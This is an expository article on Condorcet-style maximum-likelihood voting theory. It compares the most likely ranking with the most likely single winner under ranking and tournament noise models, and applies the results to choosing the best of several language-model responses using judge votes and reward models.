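# Maximum-likelihood estimation of the single best response versus the full ranking

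## Picking one response and ranking them all

A language model can write several responses to one prompt, but the user will usually see only one. The choice is often based on votes from people or other language models, who compare two responses at a time and pick the better one. Some of these votes are wrong. Maximum-likelihood estimation, a standard statistical method, selects the hypothesis under which the observed votes would have been most probable. That hypothesis may be a complete ranking of the responses or only a claim about which one is best. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, analyzed voting this way in 1785, and the same theory applies to job candidates, product designs and anything else that fallible judges compare.

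Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, give a small example from competition mathematics. The problem asks how many ways the numbers 1 to 7 can be arranged around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20. One machine-written solution gives 8, because it leaves out the rotations of the circle, and another gives the correct answer, 56. Five verifiers, each a language model instructed to judge one aspect such as logical soundness, compared the two. Four preferred the correct solution, and the fifth, which checked the units, returned no preference. Guan and Du could see from the answer key that the four were right, but someone choosing a response for a user has no answer key and needs to know how far to trust four or five such votes.

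### From votes to probabilities

The calculation assumes, as Condorcet did, that the responses have a true order of quality that nobody observes directly. In *Condorcet's theory of voting*, the economist Peyton Young (1990) describes this premise as one choice being objectively best, another second-best, and so on, with voters sometimes misperceiving which is which. Under this assumption, a judge who votes against the best response has made a mistake. But votes can also conflict because people want different things, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. In that case, "most likely best" needs another interpretation, such as the best compromise.

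A strict order is a simplification even when responses can be judged objectively, since two responses can be equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes requests such as naming a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers.

A noise model gives the probability of each possible vote once the truth is fixed. The simplest one has a single parameter, and Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012) call it the noisy comparisons model in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*. Each vote puts the truly better response first with probability p, the accuracy, which lies between one half and one, and votes are independent. A ranking model is a noise model of this kind, in which the truth is a complete order and every comparison is equally accurate.

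A reasonable round figure for p with a good judge is 0.8. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), the language model GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs of responses, and its choices agreed with reference scores about 81% of the time. That average is slightly high because 500 of the pairs set an ordinary response against a deliberately unhelpful one. Agreement also varied widely: it was 66% where the reference scores were close together and 94% where they were far apart. Using a single p for all pairs is therefore an idealisation.

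Now take two responses, A and B, and five votes, four for B and one for A, with p at 0.8. If B is truly better, four votes were right, each with probability 0.8, and one was wrong, with probability 0.2. The probability of exactly these votes is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 0.082.

If A is truly better, four votes were wrong and one was right, and the probability is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.0013.

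These two numbers are the likelihoods of the two hypotheses. A likelihood is the probability of the votes given a hypothesis, not the probability of the hypothesis given the votes, and the two likelihoods here do not add up to one. The votes are 64 times as probable if B is better as they are if A is better, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is B.

Calculating the probability that B is better also requires a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before anyone has voted. A uniform prior gives every possible order the same probability, which for two responses is one half each. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the posterior probability, the probability of each hypothesis given the votes. The posterior probability that B is better is 64/65, or about 98.5%.

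The uniform prior is easier to defend here than in most of statistics. If one model wrote all the responses independently from the same prompt, nothing distinguishes one response from another before the votes come in, so every order is equally probable. This argument fails when the responses come from models of different strength. If past experience gave A a 90% chance of being the better response, the same five votes would put B's chance at about 88%.

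The answer also depends strongly on p, the judges' accuracy. Under this noise model a vote for A cancels a vote for B, so only the margin counts, and four votes to one gives the same posterior as three to none. Each vote in the margin multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), which is 4 when p is 0.8 and 1.5 when p is 0.6. With a three-vote margin for B, lowering p from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces the posterior for B from 98.5% to 77%.

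Whether the verifiers err independently matters as much. Guan and Du used a single language model, with different instructions, for all the verifiers in each experiment, and they warn that shared errors limit how far Condorcet's reasoning about independent voters applies. The verifiers' four votes to none would give the correct solution a probability of 99.6% if they erred independently, each with p at 0.8. If all four votes repeated the same judgment, they would count as one vote, and the probability would be 80%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but it can't be determined from the votes on one pair.

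With more than two responses, the calculation is the same but covers more orders. Three responses have six possible orders. The likelihood of each order is the product of p for every vote that agrees with it and 1 − p for every vote that contradicts it. Under a uniform prior, the posterior probability of each order is its likelihood divided by the sum of all six likelihoods. Guan and Du generated eight responses for each problem, which can be ordered in 40,320 ways.

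### Best-of-n selection, reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

This matters in practice for best-of-n selection, in which a model generates n responses to a prompt, a judge or scoring model picks the one it prefers, and only that one is output. Problems with a short final answer don't need a judge, because the system can output the most common answer among the n. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *V1* that this does not work for open-ended tasks, and that generating many responses helps only if something can reliably identify a good one. When selection works, the gains are large. In experiments from *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), responses that a judge model picked from 4 candidates scored 7.8 points higher on average than a single response, and with 40 candidates the gain was 17.2 points. The average quality of the candidates hardly changed as n grew,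 so the improvement came from the selection.

The picker is often a reward model, which learns from preference data to give any response a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual form as a language model that reads a prompt and a response and, through a small extra layer, outputs one number. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or a program has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. They use the scores to train other language models and for best-of-n selection, where the response with the top score wins. Unlike a table of votes, a reward model can score responses that nobody has compared, but errors in its training votes can carry over to those scores.

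The link between votes and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a noise model in which each response i has a score s_i and

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)).

Dividing through by e^(s_i) shows that the probability depends only on the difference s_i − s_j. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so only differences between scores matter. This model drops the assumption that accuracy is the same for all pairs. Responses with close scores are hard to tell apart and those with distant scores are easy, as Landesberg measured. Under Bradley–Terry, agreement of 66% and 94% corresponds to score leads of roughly 0.7 and 2.8. Training a reward model is maximum-likelihood estimation, since it adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

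### Two questions about the same votes

Given the votes and a noise model, the most likely ranking is the complete order of the responses with the highest posterior probability. The most likely winner is the response with the highest probability of being the best. To find it, Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, add up the posterior probabilities of all the orders that put a given response first, then choose the response with the largest total.

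The uniform prior doesn't affect the comparison between full rankings, because each ranking is a single hypothesis with its own likelihood. "B is best" covers many rankings, one for each way of ordering the other responses, so the probability of the votes under it depends on how those rankings are weighted. The uniform prior weights them equally. Someone with other information about the lower places could weight them differently and reach another winner from the same votes.

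With two responses, the one at the top of the most likely ranking is also the one most likely to be best, but with three or more it may not be. Similarly, the most common full name in a town may be Maria Garcia while the most common first name is Anna, because the Annas have many different surnames. Procaccia and colleagues give the same explanation for rankings. The most likely ranking may be the only one with substantial probability that puts its top response first. Another response may come first in many rankings that are each less probable but whose probabilities add up to more.

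Even where the two answers agree, one can deserve much more confidence than the other. Suppose there are eight responses, with one vote on each of the 28 pairs and p at 0.8, and all 28 votes fit one order perfectly. That order is the most likely ranking, but its posterior probability is only about 15%, because many other orders differ from it by just a swap or two. Its top response has a 75% chance of being the best. Most of the doubt concerns the lower places, which don't affect a user who sees only one response.

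Often people need only the best item, not a full ranking. Procaccia and colleagues took up the problem because of EteRNA, an online game in which thousands of players propose and vote on designs for RNA molecules. A laboratory can synthesise only a few of the designs, and the biochemists will use just one, so they don't need to know the order of the rest. Best-of-n selection also keeps only one response. The most likely winner seems the natural target in both cases, but the choice of target also depends on the loss function, which specifies how bad each wrong pick would be.

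Condorcet did not distinguish between the two questions. He argued that an option which beats every other by a majority, now called a Condorcet winner, is statistically the most likely to be best. In an earlier article also titled *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, Young (1988) found that this is not strictly true. Condorcet's rule for finding the most likely ranking was correct, but the rule of his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda sometimes gives a better estimate of the single best option. Borda's rule in effect counts the total number of pairwise votes each option wins. Both rules need only a table of pairwise votes, such as the one from Condorcet's example with 60 voters.

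## Finding the most likely ranking and the most likely winner from one table of votes

The example has 60 voters and three options, a, b and c, and every voter compares every pair. The voters prefer b to a by 37 votes to 23, c to a by 31 to 29, and c to b by 31 to 29. Young took the example from Condorcet and used it in 1988 to show that the most likely winner can differ from the top option in the most likely ranking. Each row of this table gives the votes for one option over the others.

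| | over a | over b | over c | win count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 23 | 29 | 52 |
| b | 37 | – | 29 | 66 |
| c | 31 | 31 | – | 62 |

Option c beats each of the others, though only by two votes, so it is the Condorcet winner. Option b has the highest win count (Borda score), which makes it the Borda winner.

### The most likely ranking

The ranking cba, with the best first, puts c above b, c above a and b above a. Of the 180 votes, 31 + 31 + 37 = 99 agree with it and 81 contradict it. Under the ranking model, each agreeing vote has probability p and each contradicting vote has probability 1 − p, so the likelihood of cba is p^99 × (1 − p)^81.

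For any ranking that agrees with s of the 180 votes, the likelihood is

p^s × (1 − p)^(180 − s) = (1 − p)^180 × (p/(1 − p))^s.

The factor (1 − p)^180 is the same for every ranking, so the likelihood of a ranking is proportional to r^s, where r = p/(1 − p). Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, calls s the support for the ranking. These are the six supports in the example, with the rankings' posterior probabilities under a uniform prior at two values of p.

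| ranking | support | probability at p = 0.52 | probability at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cba | 99 | 29.2% | 60.7% |
| bca | 97 | 24.9% | 27.0% |
| bac | 95 | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| cab | 85 | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| acb | 83 | 8.1% | 0.1% |
| abc | 81 | 6.9% | 0.04% |

Since p is above one half, r is above 1, and a ranking with more support always has a higher likelihood. The most likely ranking is therefore cba whatever p is, and p affects only the size of its lead. The ranking cba is r² times as probable as bca, which is 1.17 times at p = 0.52 and 2.25 times at p = 0.6.

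The order that agrees with the most pairwise votes is the Kemeny ranking. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed it in 1959 without assuming that a true order exists. As Young recounts, Kemeny treated the voters' rankings as data and measured the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they order differently. The ranking with the smallest total distance from the voters' rankings is also the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes. Someone who thinks the voters simply want different things can therefore use it as a compromise.

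A Condorcet winner always comes first in the Kemeny ranking. Suppose some other option were directly above it. Swapping the two would change only the order of that pair, and a majority of voters prefers the new order, so the new ranking would have more support. The original therefore can't be the Kemeny ranking, which is the one with the most support.

The assumptions that votes are independent and that voters are equally accurate are easy to relax. In many elections each voter hands in a complete ranking, so the votes on one ballot can't form a cycle and are not fully independent. Procaccia and colleagues describe the usual model, in which the voter judges each pair independently and starts again whenever the judgments form a cycle. The restarts rescale the likelihood of every ranking by the same constant, so r^s still gives the right comparison. When voters differ in accuracy, Young explains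 that each vote should have a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), using that voter's own p. One voter who is right 90% of the time counts as much as about 5.4 voters who are right 60% of the time, and the most likely ranking is the one with the most weighted support.

### The most likely winner

Each option comes first in two of the six rankings. The probability that it is best is the sum of their posterior probabilities:

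P(x is best) = (sum of r^s over the rankings with x first) / (sum of r^s over all rankings).

At p = 0.52, r is about 1.083. Dividing each ranking's weight by r^81, the smallest, gives 4.22 and 1.38 for the two rankings with c first, a total of 5.60. Those with b first have 3.60 and 3.07, a total of 6.67, and those with a first have 1.17 and 1, a total of 2.17. All six weights add up to 14.44, so b is best with probability 46%, c with 39% and a with 15%. The most likely winner is b, although the most likely ranking has c at the top and c beats every other option by a majority.

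At p = 0.6 the same sums give c 61%, b 39% and a about 0.1%. The lead changes hands where the two sums are equal:

r^99 + r^85 = r^97 + r^95.

Dividing by r^85 gives r^14 + 1 = r^12 + r^10. One solution is r = 1, where p is one half, the votes carry no information and each of the three options has probability one third. The only solution above 1 is r ≈ 1.253, or p ≈ 0.556. At this value, b and c each have a probability of about 49%.

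This happens because option c has the best-supported ranking, with 99 votes, but its other ranking has only 85. Option b's two rankings have 97 and 95. When r is close to 1, two extra votes add little to a ranking's likelihood, so b's two rankings together outweigh c's. As r grows, the likelihood of the 99-vote ranking grows faster than the others and eventually exceeds that of b's two rankings combined.

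To be best, an option has to be better than both of the others. At p = 0.52, c's two-vote margin over a, taken alone, gives it only a 54% chance of being better than a. Its margin over b is also two votes, so the product of its two chances is 29%. Option b has a 46% chance of being better than c, but its 14-vote margin over a gives it a 75% chance there, and the product is 35%. These products treat the pairs as independent and so leave some probability for cycles, which the ranking model excludes. With three options, the ratios between the products are still exactly right. Elkind and Shah think that Young calculated this way in 1988.

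The best-supported ranking, cba, agrees with 99 of the 180 votes, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of p is 0.55 if cba is true. A p of 0.8 is unrealistic, because sixty independent voters with that accuracy would practically never split 31 to 29. At p = 0.55, b is slightly ahead of c, with 50% to 47%. The estimate is probably a little high, because it comes from the ranking that happens to fit the votes best. The table therefore leans slightly towards b.

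### Four options and more

With four options, we add up six rankings for each option, and the results can be stranger. Monjardet, in *"Mathématique Sociale" and Mathematics*, gives an example with seven voters and options a, b, c and d. Three voters rank them cbad, two badc and two adcb. The most likely ranking is cbad, with a support of 28 out of 42. Ordering the options by win count gives a different ranking: 13 for a, 12 for b, 11 for c and 6 for d.

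The most likely winner, found by adding up the probabilities of the rankings each option heads, changes as p rises. It is a up to p ≈ 0.55, b from there to about 0.605, and c above that. At p = 0.6, b has a 36% probability of being the best option, c has 35% and a has 28%. Choosing b then gives the highest chance of getting the best option, even though b neither has the highest win count nor heads the most likely ranking.

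Listing every ranking soon becomes impractical. Fifteen options have about 1.3 trillion. A shortcut comes from building the rankings from the bottom up. Let F(S) be the sum of r^s over all the orders of a set of options S, counting only the votes between members of S, and let F be 1 for the empty set. Some option x must come first in S, so

F(S) = sum over each x in S of r^(votes for x over the rest of S) × F(S without x).

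A computer can work out F for the small sets first and reuse the results for the larger ones. Eight responses then need 256 sets instead of 40,320 rankings, and fifteen need 32,768 sets. Replacing the sum with a maximum gives the support of the Kemeny ranking instead, and recording which x gave each maximum recovers the ranking itself. The number of sets still doubles with every added response. Procaccia and colleagues proved that finding the most likely winner is NP-hard, as is finding the most likely ranking, so no known method is fast on every large table. The method here is still practical for best-of-n selection with a dozen or so responses.

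### What "maximum likelihood" means for a winner

In ordinary statistical usage, maximum likelihood has a property called invariance, which means that the maximum-likelihood estimate of any feature of the truth is that feature of the most likely truth. Under the ranking model, the truth is a ranking and the winner is the option at its top. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the winner is therefore always the top of the most likely ranking, which in the 60-voter example is c at every p. The calculation that puts b ahead at p = 0.52 gives a different winner because it adds up the likelihoods of all the rankings with the same winner instead of keeping only the largest.

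The difference is easiest to see by splitting each option's total into two factors, one for the votes that involve the option and one for the votes between the other two:

- for b, r^66 × (r^31 + r^29)
- for c, r^62 × (r^37 + r^23)

The exponents in front are the win counts. At p = 0.52, b's four-vote lead there multiplies its likelihood relative to c's by r^4, or 1.38. The bracket is larger for c because the voters lean strongly towards b over a, but only by a factor of 1.16, so b stays ahead. Maximising keeps only the larger term in each bracket, r^31 for b and r^37 for c. This increases c's advantage in the bracket to r^6, or 1.62, and c wins. Maximising amounts to assuming that b is certainly second if c is best, which gives c full credit for 37 votes that only compared a with b. Adding the two terms allows for the possibility that a is second and those 37 voters were wrong.

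Adding the likelihoods of rankings requires weights, so the most likely winner depends on a prior over the order of the lower places and is a Bayesian quantity. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) lists equal prior probability for all rankings as the first assumption of Condorcet's model for more than two options. The dependence on a prior is easy to miss in this literature because Procaccia and colleagues and Elkind and Shah both assume a uniform prior over rankings, then use "maximum likelihood" for the option with the largest sum.

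The prior over the lower places can change the most likely winner even when every option has the same prior chance of being best. Suppose b and c are two wordings of the same answer, so a can't rank between them. The votes are the same as before, and each of the three options still has a one-third prior chance of being best. The only possible ranking with b first is then b, c, a, with a support of 97, and the only one with c first is c, b, a, with a support of 99. The most likely winner is now c at every p. At p = 0.52, c has a 47% chance of being best and b has a 40% chance.

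A noise model can also avoid a prior over the lower places by specifying only a true winner. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) treats winners and rankings as separate kinds of correct outcome. In a simple winner model, one option is best and all the others are equally good. Voters pick the best option with probability p whenever it is in the pair, and toss a coin otherwise. If every pair gets the same number of votes, the likelihood that x is best depends only on x's win count. In the 60-voter example, this makes b the maximum-likelihood winner at every p. At p = 0.6, with equal prior chances, b has an 83% probability of being best, compared with 39% under the ranking model. The winner model may be more natural for a problem with one correct solution and several wrong ones, at least if the judge has no reason to prefer one wrong solution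 to another.

### From Condorcet to Young

Borda read a paper on voting to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, but the Academy did not publish it until 1784. Condorcet was the Academy's Secretary for part of that time and thought little of Borda's work. In *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, Urken thinks Condorcet may have held the paper back, though the details are unknown. Condorcet published his own book, the *Essai*, in 1785.

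Condorcet broke each voter's ranking into propositions such as "A is better than B" and accepted every proposition that had a majority. Barnett points out in *The French Connection* (2020) that he used the vote totals only to see which side had won each pair, whereas Borda's method adds them up. The majorities could contradict each other. In one of Condorcet's examples, also with 60 voters, 33 put A above B, 42 put B above C and 35 put C above A. In such cases he used the totals again, deleting the propositions with the smallest majorities until the contradiction disappeared.

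With three options in a cycle, reversing the smallest majority gives the most likely ranking. The three majorities here add up to 110 votes, and every ranking contradicts at least one of them. Reversing A over B lowers the total by only six votes, so the order B, C, A has a support of 104, the highest of the six rankings. B is also the most likely winner at every p, since its two rankings have supports of 104 and 94, while A's have 100 and 76. The most likely winner can therefore top the most likely ranking even when the majorities form a cycle, and the table where the two answers differ has no cycle.

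Condorcet argued for the majority criterion partly by objecting to Borda. In an example with 81 voters, Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, but Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12 and so has the higher win count, 109 to 101. Condorcet thought it absurd to put Paul first, because votes about Jack were "irrelevant factors", in the translation Young quotes, in judging between Peter and Paul.

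His own noise model mostly supports him on this example. The ranking Peter, Paul, Jack agrees with 170 of the 243 votes, which suggests an accuracy p of about 0.7. At that accuracy, Peter is best with probability 70% and Paul with 30%, so the one-vote margin between them decides the more likely winner. Jack is so clearly last that further votes against him add nothing. Paul becomes the more likely winner only when p is below about 0.515, because then Jack's place is also in doubt and Paul's larger margin over him matters.

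Condorcet's mistake was in the general claim. A majority makes each proposition more probable than its opposite, and a Condorcet winner has a majority for every proposition it needs. But those propositions together may be less probable than the set another option needs, as in the earlier example where c had 54% chances against a and b. Condorcet seems to have suspected this. In the preface to the *Essai*, in Barnett's translation, he allows that his rule may depart from "the result least susceptible to error". He defends the rule on the grounds that it avoids adopting the least probable propositions and does less injustice between candidates taken two at a time. This defense concerns pairs of candidates and doesn't establish which candidate is most likely to be best.

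Readers could not agree on what the deletion rule meant for more than three candidates, and Condorcet left no worked example to settle the question. The nineteenth-century mathematician Isaac Todhunter complained that its obscurity and self-contradiction were "without any parallel". According to Monjardet, Georges-Théodule Guilbaud proposed in 1952 that Condorcet wanted the consistent ranking supported by the most votes. In 1988 Young derived the same rule from Condorcet's own assumptions about voters' errors, which gave a statistical reason to prefer that reading. The reading is still a reconstruction, and Urken notes that it omits much of what the *Essai* was about. For example, Condorcet repeatedly insisted that the competence of the voters matters more than any other feature of a voting system. Young also completed Condorcet's unfinished calculation for a single winner, and found that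 it gives Borda's count when voters are only slightly better than chance.

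## How the amount of noise changes the most likely winner

Young demonstrated the link with Borda's count on an example with three options, and Procaccia and colleagues proved it for any number of options when votes are very noisy, meaning that the judges' accuracy p is barely above one half. For any fixed number of options and of votes per pair, the most likely winner always has the highest win count when p is below some threshold. In the 60-voter example, b is the most likely winner up to p ≈ 0.556, but the threshold varies from table to table.

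### Why win counts decide when p is near one half

A ranking that agrees with s votes has a weight of r^s, where r = p/(1 − p). When p is just above one half, r is just above 1, so let r = 1 + δ, with δ tiny. Then

r^s ≈ 1 + sδ,

because the terms in δ² and higher powers are too small to matter. With m options, (m − 1)! rankings put a given option x first, and their weights add up to about

(m − 1)! × (1 + δ × average support of those rankings).

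The most likely winner is therefore the option whose rankings have the highest average support. To find that average, consider how many of these rankings each vote agrees with. A vote for x over another option agrees with all of them, and a vote against x agrees with none. A vote between two other options, y and z, agrees with exactly half, because each ranking with y above z has a twin in which y and z have swapped places. The average support is

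win count of x + ½ × number of votes between the other options.

If every pair received the same number of votes, the second term is the same for every option, so the options' average supports differ only by their win counts. In the 60-voter table, that term is 30, and the average supports are 96 for b, 92 for c and 82 for a.

If some pairs received more votes than others, the same reasoning leads to comparing responses by wins minus losses instead of wins. A response with six wins and four losses then comes behind one with three wins and no losses. This matters for anyone who collects extra votes to settle close calls.

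As p rises, the neglected terms start to matter, and a few rankings with very high support can make up for a lower average. This eventually happens for c in the 60-voter example. An option has such rankings when the judges agree strongly about the order of the *other* options.

The theorem covers almost no realistic case. Procaccia and colleagues bounded the error of the approximation, and their bound requires 1/r to be within 2^(−n·m(m−1)/2) of 1, where n is the number of votes per pair. For ten options and ten voters, that is 2^(−450), or less than 10^(−135). This is far stricter than necessary. The error in each weight is at most s(s − 1)/2 times the square of the distance between 1/r and 1, and with this estimate a distance of about 1/100,000 is small enough. Even that requires p to be below about 0.5000025, because the guarantee must hold for every possible table, including those in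 which the leader is one vote ahead and a very small error in the weights can change the winner.

The practical case for counting wins therefore rests on simulations. Procaccia and colleagues simulated ten voters and ten options with p at 0.55, and found that picking by win count was almost indistinguishable from picking the most likely winner.

### Low noise, and why more votes have the same effect

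When p is close to 1, the best-supported ranking outweighs all the others together. Suppose the Kemeny ranking has support S, and so weight r^S. An option that heads no Kemeny ranking heads (m − 1)! other rankings, each with support at most S − 1, so their total weight is at most (m − 1)! × r^(S−1). This is less than r^S when r exceeds (m − 1)!. The most likely winner then always heads a Kemeny ranking, as Procaccia and colleagues showed while proving another result.

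The condition is p above 2/3 for three options, 0.857 for four, and 0.9998 for eight. These figures are also for the least favourable table, where the Kemeny ranking is one vote ahead of any ranking with a different option on top. If the lead is g votes, r^g only has to exceed (m − 1)!. With eight options and a 20-vote lead, p above 0.605 is enough.

The size of the lead depends on the number of votes, so p alone doesn't determine whether a table is in the high-noise or the low-noise range. Copying every vote t times multiplies every support by t and turns each weight from r^s into (r^t)^s. This gives the same posterior probabilities as keeping the original table but having more accurate judges, with r^t in place of r. If 600 voters had split in the same proportions as Condorcet's 60, b would be the more likely winner only below p ≈ 0.506. Elkind and Shah point out that, for this reason,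 no value of p above one half counts as high noise for every number of votes.

Combining two groups of voters can therefore change the most likely winner, even when both groups agree on it. Suppose two separate groups of 60 voters have identical tables, with p at 0.55. In each group, b is slightly more likely to be the winner, but when the votes are pooled, c is more likely, by about 61% to 39%. Social choice theorists call a rule consistent if two groups that choose the same winner separately also choose it when they vote together, so choosing the most likely winner is not a consistent rule. The winner changes because the pooled votes make it more certain that b is better than a, so b's large margin over a counts for less and c's small margins over both count for more.

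Procaccia and colleagues justify their interest in high noise by saying that with better judges, any reasonable method would find the truth from relatively little data. That argument is fair if votes are easy to collect, but it is less convincing for eight responses with one vote per pair, where the best response can remain in doubt even if all the votes are consistent with a single ranking.

### How accurate judges must be for a Condorcet winner to be safe

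A Condorcet winner always heads the Kemeny ranking, so it is also the most likely winner when noise is low enough. *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) gives an unfavourable case for how low the noise must be. Slightly more than half of the voters rank c first, then b, then all the other options. The rest rank b first, then the other options, and c last. Option c is therefore the Condorcet winner, beating each of the others by two votes.

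Suppose that everyone agrees on the order of the options other than c, and that there are many voters. That order is then practically certain and only c's place in it is in doubt. Each place that c moves down costs two votes of support and divides the weight of the ranking by r². With many options, the probability that c is best is

1 / (1 + 1/r² + 1/r⁴ + …) = 1 − 1/r².

Whenever c is not the best, b is, so b is more likely to be best if r² is below 2, which means p is below about 0.586.

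Azari Soufiani and colleagues left open whether a Condorcet winner can lose at higher values of p. It can if the number of voters is odd, because the Condorcet winner c may then beat each alternative by only one vote. With these margins, each place c drops in the ranking divides the weight by r instead of r², so c's probability falls to 1 − 1/r. As a result, b is more likely to be best than c whenever r is below 2, which is when p is below 2/3.

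When p is above 2/3, the Condorcet winner is always the most likely best option. If it is j places below the top of a ranking, moving it to the top takes it past j options, each of which it beats by at least one vote. The new ranking therefore has at least j more votes of support, and the old one has at most 1/r^j of its weight. Summing over all j shows that the rankings headed by the Condorcet winner have at least 1 − 1/r of the total weight. This lower bound is 50% at p = 2/3, 57% at p = 0.7 and 75% at p = 0.8.

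This guarantee is useful for best-of-n selection. If the votes follow the ranking model with p = 0.8, a response that beats each of the others has at least a 75% chance of being the best, however narrow its margins and however many responses there are. The cases with p below two thirds also look rather contrived, because they require voters to agree unanimously on the order of a long list of options, which voters with an accuracy of 0.55 would practically never do.

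### The tournament model and the correction of Young

The formulas so far assume that the truth is an order. Young intended to make the same assumption in 1988, but Elkind and Shah think he used products of pairwise chances, which belong to a different model, the tournament model. Azari Soufiani and colleagues, who worked on the same problem independently, report that Xia later confirmed that Young used the tournament model.

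In the tournament model, the truth consists of a separate answer for each pair of options, and these answers may form a cycle, with A truly better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Elkind and Shah argue that this can happen when quality has several dimensions. Suppose three responses rank A, B, C by accuracy, B, C, A by clarity, and C, A, B by completeness. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three criteria.

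In this model, an option is the best if it is truly better than every other option. Under a uniform prior, where each pair is equally likely to go either way, the probability that a best option exists among m options is m/2^(m−1), which is three quarters for three options, one half for four and one sixteenth for eight. One sixteenth seems much too low for eight responses from one language model.

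The advantage of the model is that the pairs are independent. If d is x's margin over y, which is negative if x lost, the votes put the odds that x is truly better at r^d to 1. The probability that x is truly better than every other option is the product

P(x is best) = product over every other option y of 1 / (1 + r^(−d)).

The products for all the options add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that no option is the best.

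With three options, the product still gives the same winner as the ranking model, because if x is best, only one pair is left, and one pair can't form a cycle. With four options, the other three can be related in eight ways, two of which are cycles. The tournament model includes all eight, while the ranking model includes only the six that are orders. With eight options, the other seven can be related in 2,097,152 ways, of which 5,040 are orders.

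An example from Elkind and Shah shows the difference with only three voters. They rank four options abcd, dabc and cdba.

| | over a | over b | over c | over d | win count | sum of losing margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| b | 1 | – | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| d | 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 5 | 1 |

Options a and d each win two comparisons by one vote and lose one by one vote. Their products are identical, so under the tournament model they are equally likely to be best at every p. At p = 0.8, a and d each have a 12.8% probability of being best, b and c each have 3.2%, and the probability that there is no best option is 68%.

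Under the ranking model, d is ahead of a at every p, and at p = 0.8 it leads by 51% to 29%. The difference comes from the votes among the other three options. If d is best, the majorities among a, b and c fit the order abc. If a is best, b beats c, c beats d and d beats b, so every order of those three contradicts at least one majority. This cycle makes a less likely to be best under the ranking model, where cycles can only come from mistaken votes, but not under the tournament model, where the cycle might be real.

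Elkind and Shah also give a table from eight voters for which the two models have different single winners, again at every p. In both examples, the leading options are tied on win count. When one option alone has the highest win count, it wins under both models for p close enough to one half, because the first-order expansion of the product also depends only on the win count.

At high accuracy the models give different results more often. When r is large, a factor in the product is close to 1 if x won the comparison and close to r^(−d) if x lost it by d votes. The product is roughly 1/r raised to the sum of x's losing margins, so the most likely winner is the option with the smallest sum. Young had named the option whose worst single comparison is least bad. With three options and no tied pairs, these rules always give the same winner, since either there is a Condorcet winner, which has no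 losses, or the majorities form a cycle and each option loses exactly once. With four options the results can differ. An option that loses two comparisons by three votes each has a smaller worst loss than one that loses a single comparison by five, but its losing margins add up to six instead of five. At p = 0.8, the first option is about a quarter as likely as the second to be the best, if both win their other comparisons clearly.

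Young's calculation therefore needs two corrections. The product applies to the tournament model, and even in that model its low-noise limit is the sum, not the worst case.

| | p close to one half | p close to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ranking model | highest win count | top of a Kemeny ranking |
| tournament model | highest win count | smallest sum of losing margins |

The two entries on the right are related. The Kemeny ranking is the one that minimizes the total margin of the majorities it contradicts. For the best ranking with x on top, this total is the sum of x's losing margins plus the margins of the majorities that the order of the remaining options must contradict. The tournament model uses only the first part. In the example with three voters, the total is 1 + 0 for d and 1 + 1 for a. Elkind and Shah proved that choosing the option with the smallest sum of losing margins never gives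 more than twice the minimum total, and a reaches exactly that limit. In their simulations with five or seven options and as many voters, the average total was less than 0.3% above the minimum, compared with about 1% when picking by win count.

Which model is right depends on whether the options have a true order. If they do, as the first section assumed for responses to one prompt, the ranking model is right and the product only approximates it. Azari Soufiani and colleagues simulated votes on five options with no true order, where each option is truly better than two others and worse than the remaining two. With p at about 0.67 or 0.91, the option with the smallest sum of losing margins differed from the top of the Kemeny ranking in about 30% of the tables, even with as many as 2,000 voters. At p ≈ 0.53, they differed in about 10%. The choice of model can therefore matter however much data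 there is, but the simulation doesn't show which rule picks better, because none of its options is truly the best.

### Computing the answer

Each option's product has only m − 1 factors, so a computer can calculate these products for thousands of options. Multiplying very small factors can give a number too small for the computer to represent accurately, but adding their logarithms avoids this.

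For the ranking model, finding the most likely winner is NP-hard. Procaccia and colleagues proved this by setting p so high that the most likely winner is also the top of a Kemeny ranking. Their proof left open whether the problem is easier with noisier judges. Azari Soufiani and colleagues showed that it is still NP-hard for any fixed p. Copying each vote enough times moves a table into the low-noise range, so a fast method for that p would also find the top of a Kemeny ranking quickly. The extreme of high noise may be the only exception. There, a unique leader in the win count is certain to be the most likely winner. Elkind and Shah could not determine how hard it is to break a tie, but they suspect that this is NP-hard too.

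When there are twenty or fewer responses, a laptop can still pick one using the exact method from the previous section, so the user has no computational reason to switch to the tournament model.

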